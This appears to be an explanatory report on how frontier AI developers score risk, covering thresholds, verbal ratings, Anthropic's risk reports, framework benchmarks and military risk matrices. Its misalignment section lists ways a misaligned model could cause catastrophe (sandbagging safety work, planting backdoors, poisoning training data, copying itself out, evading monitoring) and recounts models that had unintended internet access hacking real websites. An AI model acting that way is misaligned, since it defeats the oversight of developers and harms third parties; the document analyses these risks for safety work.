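# Reducing subjectivity in risk scoring for frontier AI safety frameworks

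## What a risk score is and where judgement enters it

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable, general-purpose AI systems sets out which severe risks it tracks, how it assesses them and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI.

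Whether a developer releases a model, adds safeguards or pauses development can depend on the model's risk rating. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that Meta tied its thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold release or release the model. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for a model named Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and confirmed the rating in September (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's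 most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and expected harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of a stated harm within a stated period. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. Risk combines likelihood and severity, and a risk score is any label, rank or number that summarises the two.

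A likelihood means little without the period of time it covers. For example, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure every 114,155 aircraft-years.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, which is the average loss per period over the long run. Suppose hazard A has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 200 people. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2 deaths a year. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 2 million people, and its expected harm is also 2 deaths a year. Few people would treat A and B as interchangeable, and regulators tend not to either. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators more often limit fatalities with several pairs of likelihood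 and severity than with a single expected value. Using several pairs allows a regulator to require that larger accidents be much rarer.

### Ordinal and ratio scales

Assessors can express likelihood and severity as numbers (a 3% chance), ranges (1–5%) or words ("likely"). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows all three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the Code's examples, which range from a bare label such as "moderate" to a grid of percentage and euro bands.

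Numbering verbal ratings can lead people to confuse two kinds of scale. Deaths and dollars are measured on a ratio scale, which has a constant unit and a zero that means none, so 4 deaths are twice as many as 2. Levels 1 to 5 on a rating form normally make up an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose severity level 1 covers up to 10 deaths, level 2 up to 100, level 3 up to 1,000 and level 4 up to 10,000. An accident at the top of level 4 then kills a hundred times as many people as one at the top of level 2. Another company might use the same numbers but define level 4 as only slightly worse than level 2.

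Arithmetic on ordinal levels has no set meaning, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose hazard C has likelihood 2 and severity 4, while hazard D has 3 for both. Multiplying gives 8 for C and 9 for D, so D ranks higher. Renumbering the four levels of each scale as 1, 2, 3 and 10 preserves their order, which is all an ordinal scale records, but the products become 20 for C and 9 for D, so C ranks higher. Arithmetic is meaningful if somebody has fixed the distances between levels in a suitable way. For example, if every step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, the levels behave like logarithms, and adding them tracks the order of magnitude of the expected harm.

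Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn that a quantitative score can leave out uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare unlike domains.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. In the UK nuclear industry, for instance, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limits on how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers added safeguards, and it need not include a probability or death toll. Usage varies, and in 2023 OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for what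 were, on these definitions, capability thresholds.

Developers rely mainly on capability thresholds because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate what people will do with it. But capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Murray and colleagues object that current frameworks measure the source of the risk but not the risk itself. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues add that outsiders cannot tell whether tiers in different domains represent equal risks, because developers rarely map the tiers to likelihoods and consequences.

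Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then work back along the pathways to harm to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed it, and then rely mostly on the resulting capability thresholds. Under the EU Code, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must define risk tiers by model capabilities and may also add risk estimates. Any sensible capability threshold depends on an estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm, even if the people who chose the threshold never wrote the estimate down.

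### One hazard from scenario to label

An example, with invented figures, shows where judgement enters a risk score. A fictional developer wants to know whether a new model would increase the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The steps loosely follow the method of Murray and colleagues, who calculate risk from how often attacks are attempted, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

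The team starts by choosing a threat scenario, which consists of an actor, a target and a method. It settles on mid-sized criminal groups, regional hospital networks and fraudulent emails that trick staff into giving up passwords. It also decides to measure harm in US dollars. These choices exclude state-backed attackers and deaths from delayed treatment from the score. The breadth of the scenario also affects which limit is fair. US space regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that splits its scenarios finely and keeps the same limit for each allows itself more total risk.

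Next, the model is tested in a simulated hospital network, where it completes 60% of the tasks. People chose those tasks, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts it had and the definition of success. The 60% measures the model's performance in the simulation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks typically provide no direct mapping from test results to real harm. It proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by one term for how common the relevant situations are and another for severity, but people have to estimate those terms too.

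The team must then estimate uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and access to more valuable or better defended targets. The team's experts expect the model to affect the first two:

| | Without the model | With the model |
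|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The model therefore adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. The experts supplied the 6 and the 1% after looking at the 60%; no test produced either figure. Somebody also chose the baseline in the left-hand column. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues document that developers have used baselines including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide how much risk has accumulated. If each of five successive models adds 20% to the risk of its predecessor, every increase looks modest, but the total risk grows by a factor of about 2.5.

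To get from uplift to likelihood, the team judges how many of the extra attacks its own safeguards will prevent. It assumes that refusals and account monitoring will prevent half, which leaves 0.2 a year. If attacks occur independently, that is roughly an 18% chance of at least one extra attack in a given year. The team also chooses the one-year window. Koessler and colleagues point out that 12 months suits the business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

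For severity, the experts think a successful attack could cost from $5 million to $500 million. The team enters $50 million for a typical case. It could have entered a figure for a bad case, or included losses that spread to insurers and neighbouring hospitals. The team's estimate of expected harm is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million a year.

The last step is to assign a label. On the company's scale, expected harm below $25 million a year is "moderate" and anything above is "high", so the hazard is "moderate". If a sceptical colleague assumes the safeguards have no effect, expected harm doubles to $20 million, which is still "moderate". If another colleague accepts the safeguards but puts the damage at $100 million per attack, the result is the same. Both changes together give $40 million, which is "high", though neither colleague has made an identifiable mistake.

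Existing frameworks rarely show the middle of this chain. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that developers rely heavily on model tests and leave it unclear how the results translate into likelihood and severity. Someone still makes that judgement, but without recording figures that others can check. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out a threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

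### Four kinds of subjectivity

The word "subjective" covers at least four different faults. First, raters can disagree with each other. Given the same test result, one expert might put the chance of a successful attack at 1% and another at 5%. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Second, a single rater can be inconsistent, answering 1% today and 3% next month on identical evidence.

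Shared bias is harder to see because when all the experts err in the same direction, their agreement looks like accuracy. This may happen, perhaps because they have read the same reports or work for the same firm. Someone who deliberately distorts a score picks the scenario, baseline or damage figure that gives the answer they want. Koessler and colleagues expect the pressure to distort scores to grow once a risk estimate determines whether a product ships, since companies can exploit the uncertainty in the process to get the results they want.

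A method can reduce one of these faults without reducing the others, and averaging is the clearest case. Each expert's estimate can be modelled as the truth, plus a bias shared by the whole group, plus a personal error. If the personal errors are independent and of similar size, averaging *n* experts divides the typical personal error by √*n*, so 16 experts cut it to a quarter. The shared bias is unchanged. Written definitions of "likely" can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. Testing experts on questions with known answers can expose a shared bias, but only on subjects where answers exist. Outside assessors may have less reason to distort a score, but they may also disagree more.

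### The judgement that no scoring method removes

Even if all four faults were fixed and everyone accepted the figure of $10 million a year, somebody would still have to decide whether that is too much. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a normative question, which depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Among established industries and jurisdictions, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI, but for now developers often make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the company has committed to explaining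 whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

A method can improve the estimate that reaches those decision-makers, and there are four competing approaches. Developers mostly use capability thresholds with verbal ratings. The alternatives are defined scales, often set out in a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood and severity categories); numerical estimates from experts whose accuracy has been tested; and Delphi panels, whose members revise anonymous estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Supporters of these approaches disagree about what categories hide, how much the form of a question affects the answer, whether structured estimates are accurate for new hazards, and whether interested parties can manipulate the score.

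## How developers rate risk now, with capability thresholds and verbal ratings

Most frontier developers test what a model can do, compare the results with a written capability threshold, and then argue in prose how much risk remains after safeguards. They rarely give a probability for the harm, and there is a reasonable case for omitting one.

Part of the case is that nobody can check the probability of an event that has never happened. Suppose a pessimist puts the annual chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 in 100 and an optimist puts it at 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the pessimist is right and 99.9% if the optimist is right, so observing such a decade would do little to settle their dispute.

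Capability tests are easier to check because other people can repeat them. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), relays scores of 50.3% for the model Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model, Model 2. Another team with access to the models and the problems could rerun the test, but that would not verify Anthropic's view that a model scoring 85% could replace its research staff.

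A written argument also lets critics challenge a particular premise. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating, which rested largely on a staff survey (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic has used the same approach to correct one of its own risk assessments. For eleven months, its filters against bioweapons assistance did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during this period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later wrote that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revised its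 rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A probability alone would have contained no stated premise to correct. But outside readers could not have found this gap in February, because only the company had the missing information.

### What triggers a level

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all define their levels mainly by what a model can do. At OpenAI, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. Before setting levels, OpenAI decides which risks to track, requiring each to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The plausibility test involves judging likelihood, but it gives only a yes or no, not an estimate.

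Google DeepMind's triggers are called critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Among the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google DeepMind covered all four domains they suggest: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated machine-learning research. They also found that Google DeepMind relies more than Meta does on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

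Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, particularly for individuals or small groups with limited resources. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. In the Mythos 5 system card, the technical document that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It described the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The label "below CB-2" therefore covers both models far below the threshold and models that their developer finds hard to place.

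Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. The company treats this as an early warning. It is most concerned about a feedback loop in which AI research multiplies effective progress by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Asked how likely the resulting harms are, Anthropic wrote in August that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It called them "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all the work of research.

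Of the three companies, Anthropic has gone furthest beyond thresholds. The third version of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a line and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of one of its system cards. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Under the policy, the company publishes periodic risk reports that end in a verbal rating for each hazard. In its first *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic gave these ratings:

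| Hazard | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The company considers both the marginal risk of each hazard, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If competitors already offer something similar, a model can therefore have a low marginal risk even in a dangerous industry.

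### Anthropic's August 2026 rating of misalignment

The second of these reports gives an unusually detailed verbal rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, mainly for Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if it can affect the model's output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. This excludes honest mistakes, but in February the company included "more innocent mistakes" among the causes of sabotage, so the February and August ratings do not cover quite the same hazard.

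Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort across safety research or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use, or poison that model's training data. It could copy itself out of the company's control or keep running inside the company without authorisation. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

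Anthropic rates the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It deals separately with deliberately engineered misalignment and with harm through pathways outside the list, then divides the remaining harm by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any form that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

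For each type, the expected harm is a product of three factors, *p* × *h* × *u*. Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Adding the three products gives the total for the eight pathways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains no numbers for these factors in its headline claims, which rate them in words:

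| Type of misalignment | Probability (*p*) | Harm if it occurs (*h*) | Mitigation (determines *u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Expected harm "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated jointly with harm | Expected harm "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |

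Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure its parts. It is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. For example, Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to mitigate pervasive misalignment, because misalignment that nobody has detected is hard to mitigate. Suppose Anthropic thinks safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm and Mowshowitz thinks 90%. Changing 40% to 90% only slightly more than doubles the product. But if one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 100, their products differ by a factor of 100.

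Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, the training process, and tests of the models' alignment. Taken separately, two of these lead it to "unlikely" and two to "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. In an illustrative case that starts from even odds, an argument for "unlikely" alone would reduce the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and an argument for "somewhat unlikely" alone would reduce them to 1 to 2. The combined odds would be 1 to 64, or about 1.5%, if all four arguments used independent evidence, but the probability would stay near 20% if they all used the same evidence.

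The arguments share at least one important assumption. Anthropic believes its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If they did, a clean record in testing would be weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail. So the true combined probability is probably between the two figures in the illustration, but the verbal ratings don't show where.

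The claims about mitigation have a similar problem. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would usually need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one. This argument is persuasive if each attempt has a separate chance of being detected, but much less so if every attempt exploits the same blind spot. Mowshowitz points to a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The episode weakens the assumption that Anthropic would notice such attempts, although it did not involve a model trying to hide from monitoring.

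### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The February rating was almost the same. By April 2026, Anthropic considered the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the category stayed the same even though the risk had increased. In August, it raised the overall rating to "low".

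According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the August change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and added that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Those disclosures are not among the factors in the table. In a later system card, Anthropic again attributed the change to increased uncertainty. In effect, it published a higher rating than the one it reached through its arguments because it had become less confident in them.

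This is a sound reason to raise a rating, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 if it contains a serious error. With a 5% chance of such an error, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000. That is roughly 50 times the figure the argument supports, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. An assessor rating a very small risk therefore has to estimate the chance of an error in the reasoning. Anthropic made an adjustment of this kind without stating its size.

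Mowshowitz identifies another problem with the claim that the arguments still supported an overall rating of "very low". Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. If the words form a single ordered scale, the overall rating had to be at least "low" even without the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic could answer that "low" means something different for a component than for the total, but then readers could not combine the ratings. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" for the overall risk.

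People inside Anthropic also disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the assessment. According to The Next Web, its review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### What the words stand for

Anthropic defines many of its terms. The August definitions cover misalignment itself, unmitigated harm, and misalignment that is coherent, pervasive, naturally emerging, known, severe, harm-inducing or high-stakes. For instance, misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. These definitions specify what the company is rating but not the levels of the rating. Mowshowitz, who went through the definitions one by one, knew of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

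Anthropic came closer to a numerical definition for the size of the harm. In February, it said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. Anthropic did not give the baseline risk, and a 50% increase adds half a percentage point to a 1% risk but five points to a 10% risk. It described the likelihood of sabotage in words. It would consider the impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These descriptions help a reader rank situations by likelihood, but not measure how much more likely one is than another.

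As far as the published definitions go, then, the words do not stand for numbers. This matters more when ratings describe factors in a product, because differences in interpretation multiply. Take a worst case of one million deaths, and suppose that an assessor rates all three factors "low": the probability of misalignment, the harm as a fraction of the worst case, and the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table shows the expected deaths for readers who attach different values to the word:

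| Value given to "low" | Product of three factors | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.000125 | 125 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 8,000 |

A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% will probably do so for all three factors, so a tenfold difference between readers over that word becomes a thousandfold difference in the product. The spread would be smaller if a different person rated each factor and their interpretations varied independently, because some high readings would offset low ones. If each reading were typically off by a factor of 10, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 54 (10^√3).

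Loosely defined verbal ratings also make errors hard to spot. Anthropic says that alignment risk remains "low" in one version of the system card for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, and "very low" in an otherwise identical sentence in another version. Both ratings fit the rest of the passage equally well.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Anthropic's verbal ratings are more detailed than what most developers offer. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one as promised in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

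Researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring in three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

In risk analysis and evaluation, a full score would require a company to state the most risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. It would then have to translate that limit into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a given level on an indicator of risk, the safeguards must reach a given level on an indicator of control, and the company must explain why the pair keeps the remaining risk within the limit. The results were poor:

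| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% in governance but only 28% in risk analysis. This suggests that governance is weak largely because companies don't copy what others already do, whereas no company has a good method of risk analysis to copy. No company published probability or severity scores for the scenarios it had identified. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

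These scores warrant some caution because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and rewards numerical risk limits, the practice in dispute. A defender of verbal ratings could reasonably reply that the developers lost marks for not setting limits they think they cannot set well. The team also checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, so a badly chosen threshold could score as well as a good one. It assessed the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, before the company began publishing its current risk reports.

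The exercise also shows how much a score can depend on the scorer's choices. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. They attribute the difference to what each project counted, since theirs considered only written commitments. They also accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" meets a criterion, a difference of 25 percentage points.

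### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. It requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale risks from such models.

Companies must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The capability tiers they define for this purpose must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, and they must allow a safety margin for error in their assessments.

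The Code therefore requires more than capability thresholds, because signatories must also address likelihood. But they can do so in words such as "unlikely", and the Code does not require them to base their capability tiers on the answer. Signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can ask what "unlikely" means even if the public cannot.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own commitments. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could much more easily show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run than that it broke a promise to keep risk "low", so the law may give developers a reason to prefer vague ratings.

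### Whether capability thresholds should rest on a risk threshold

The ransomware example shows how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues propose. The fictional developer's limit was $25 million a year in expected harm. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help. With 60 attempts a year, 0.2 successes a year without the model, safeguards that prevent half of the extra attacks and damage of $50 million per attack, the expected harm in millions of dollars is:

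½ × (60*s* − 0.2) × 50

This reaches $25 million when *s* is 2%. The developer would therefore set its capability threshold at the test score that its experts think corresponds to a 2% success rate against real hospitals. The current model, with an estimated success rate of 1%, falls below the threshold. If an attack costs $100 million instead, the threshold falls to a success rate of about 1.2%, just above the current model's.

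The main objection to using capability thresholds alone is that a company could rely on the damage figure, the number of attempts and the strength of its safeguards but publish only the test score. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit limit defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to examine. An explicit limit would also make it easier to see when a company relaxes its standards.

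Declining to estimate likelihood can also affect which hazards a company considers. Cohere excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI from its framework on the grounds that studies of the likelihood of such harms are methodologically immature. Poor evidence about a risk is a reason to give a wide range of estimates, but leaving the risk out has the same practical effect as estimating it at zero.

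The developers' best reply is that a number would misrepresent what they know. Anthropic says its staff disagree about how likely automated research is to cause harm, and a single published figure would conceal that disagreement. Halting a product because an estimate rose from 0.9% to 1.1% also makes little sense when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, so they would still base most decisions on capability thresholds while risk estimates remain unreliable.

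The reply is a convincing argument against letting a single estimate decide whether a model ships, but a weaker one against writing estimates down. A developer whose staff disagree could publish the range of their estimates alongside the verbal rating and the reasoning. Readers of the August assessment would then know whether the estimates of the senior people who argued over "very low" and "low" differed by a factor of two or a thousand.

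## The case for defined scales and risk matrices

The most direct way to fix undefined verbal ratings is to define each level in words or numbers. A risk matrix does this for both likelihood and severity. Engineers, hospitals and armed forces have used risk matrices for decades, and supporters argue that AI developers could adopt them without waiting for better evidence about the hazards.

### How to build a matrix

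The builder chooses categories for each axis, typically three to six, and defines each one. The builder then gives every cell of the grid a risk level, usually a colour, and attaches an action to each level, such as stopping work or getting a senior official's approval.

The boundaries between colours in a risk matrix act as a risk threshold, because they mark which pairs of likelihood and severity are acceptable. A word like "low" can mix up how large a risk is with how much risk to tolerate. Drawing the boundaries before any assessment begins keeps these two judgements separate.

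*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, shows the method in detail. This 2012 edition has four severity categories, and meeting any one of the conditions in a row is enough:

| Severity category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
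| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | One or more lost work days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The assessor pairs the severity category with one of five probability levels and reads off the risk level:

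| Probability level | Meaning over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
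| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it may not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that engineers have removed. The assessor records each result as a code. For example, a Marginal hazard with a Remote probability is 3D, and its risk level is Medium. The previous edition, 882D, numbered the cells from 1 to 20, and the newer codes have the small advantage that nobody can add or average them.

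The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Defense Department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but only the official in charge of a group of programmes can accept a Serious one, and only the service's acquisition chief can accept a High one. A programme can use different definitions only with formal approval, and it must derive them from the standard's tables.

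### Applying the military definitions to AI

These categories would need changes before a frontier developer could use them. One death and a million deaths both count as Catastrophic, so the scale would need more levels at the top. The developer would also have to decide what an "item" is. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is Improbable for any one conversation, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The standard addresses a similar problem in military equipment by giving a second set of probability definitions for a whole fleet.

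In the ransomware example, two assessors could agree on the probability of an attack and still give different ratings, depending on whether they followed the scale's words or the numbers once attached to them. The fictional developer expected 0.2 extra attacks a year at $50 million each, which makes the hazard Catastrophic. If the model stays in service for two years, the chance of at least one extra attack is about 33%. That sounds like "unlikely, but possible", so the probability is Remote and the risk level is Serious. But 882D attached numbers to the same words and classed anything above a 10% chance over an item's life as Frequent, which would make the risk level High.

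*MIL-STD-882E* generally prefers numerical data on how often a hazard occurs, and it treats Improbable as less than one in a million. Where no such data exist, it accepts the verbal descriptions. Software is an exception because, according to the standard, historical data cannot show how likely a particular software function is to fail. Assessors instead combine severity with how much control the software has over hardware, rated from autonomous control to no effect on safety.

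The resulting index, from 1 to 5, determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. If software can cause a catastrophic accident by acting autonomously, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only informs an operator's decisions, they can skip the design and code analysis.

Frontier developers could borrow this approach, since checking whether an AI agent can run commands without human approval is much easier than estimating how often it will cause a disaster. The approach suits accidents and misaligned behaviour better than misuse, because a chatbot with no control over equipment could still help someone build a weapon just by answering questions.

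### Why supporters prefer categories

A developer may have to assess hundreds of scenarios, and new ones arise whenever a model gains an ability or somebody finds a way around its safeguards. Placing a scenario in a category can take minutes, whereas a careful expert estimate can take days of preparation and interviews. The developer can therefore sort scenarios with a matrix first, then have experts focus on those in the highest-risk cells.

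Shared definitions also let organisations compare results. The USAF Airworthiness Office's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* applies the military standard to programmes that design, buy, lease, modify or operate aircraft, so a contractor and an air base can use "Critical" in the same sense. AI developers have not agreed on shared definitions with each other or with anyone else. For example, "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's framework but the second-highest severity category in the military standard.

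A risk matrix lets non-specialists use a specialist's assessment. A virologist or security engineer places the hazard in a cell of the matrix, and a manager who knows neither subject can see from the cell's colour what has to happen next.

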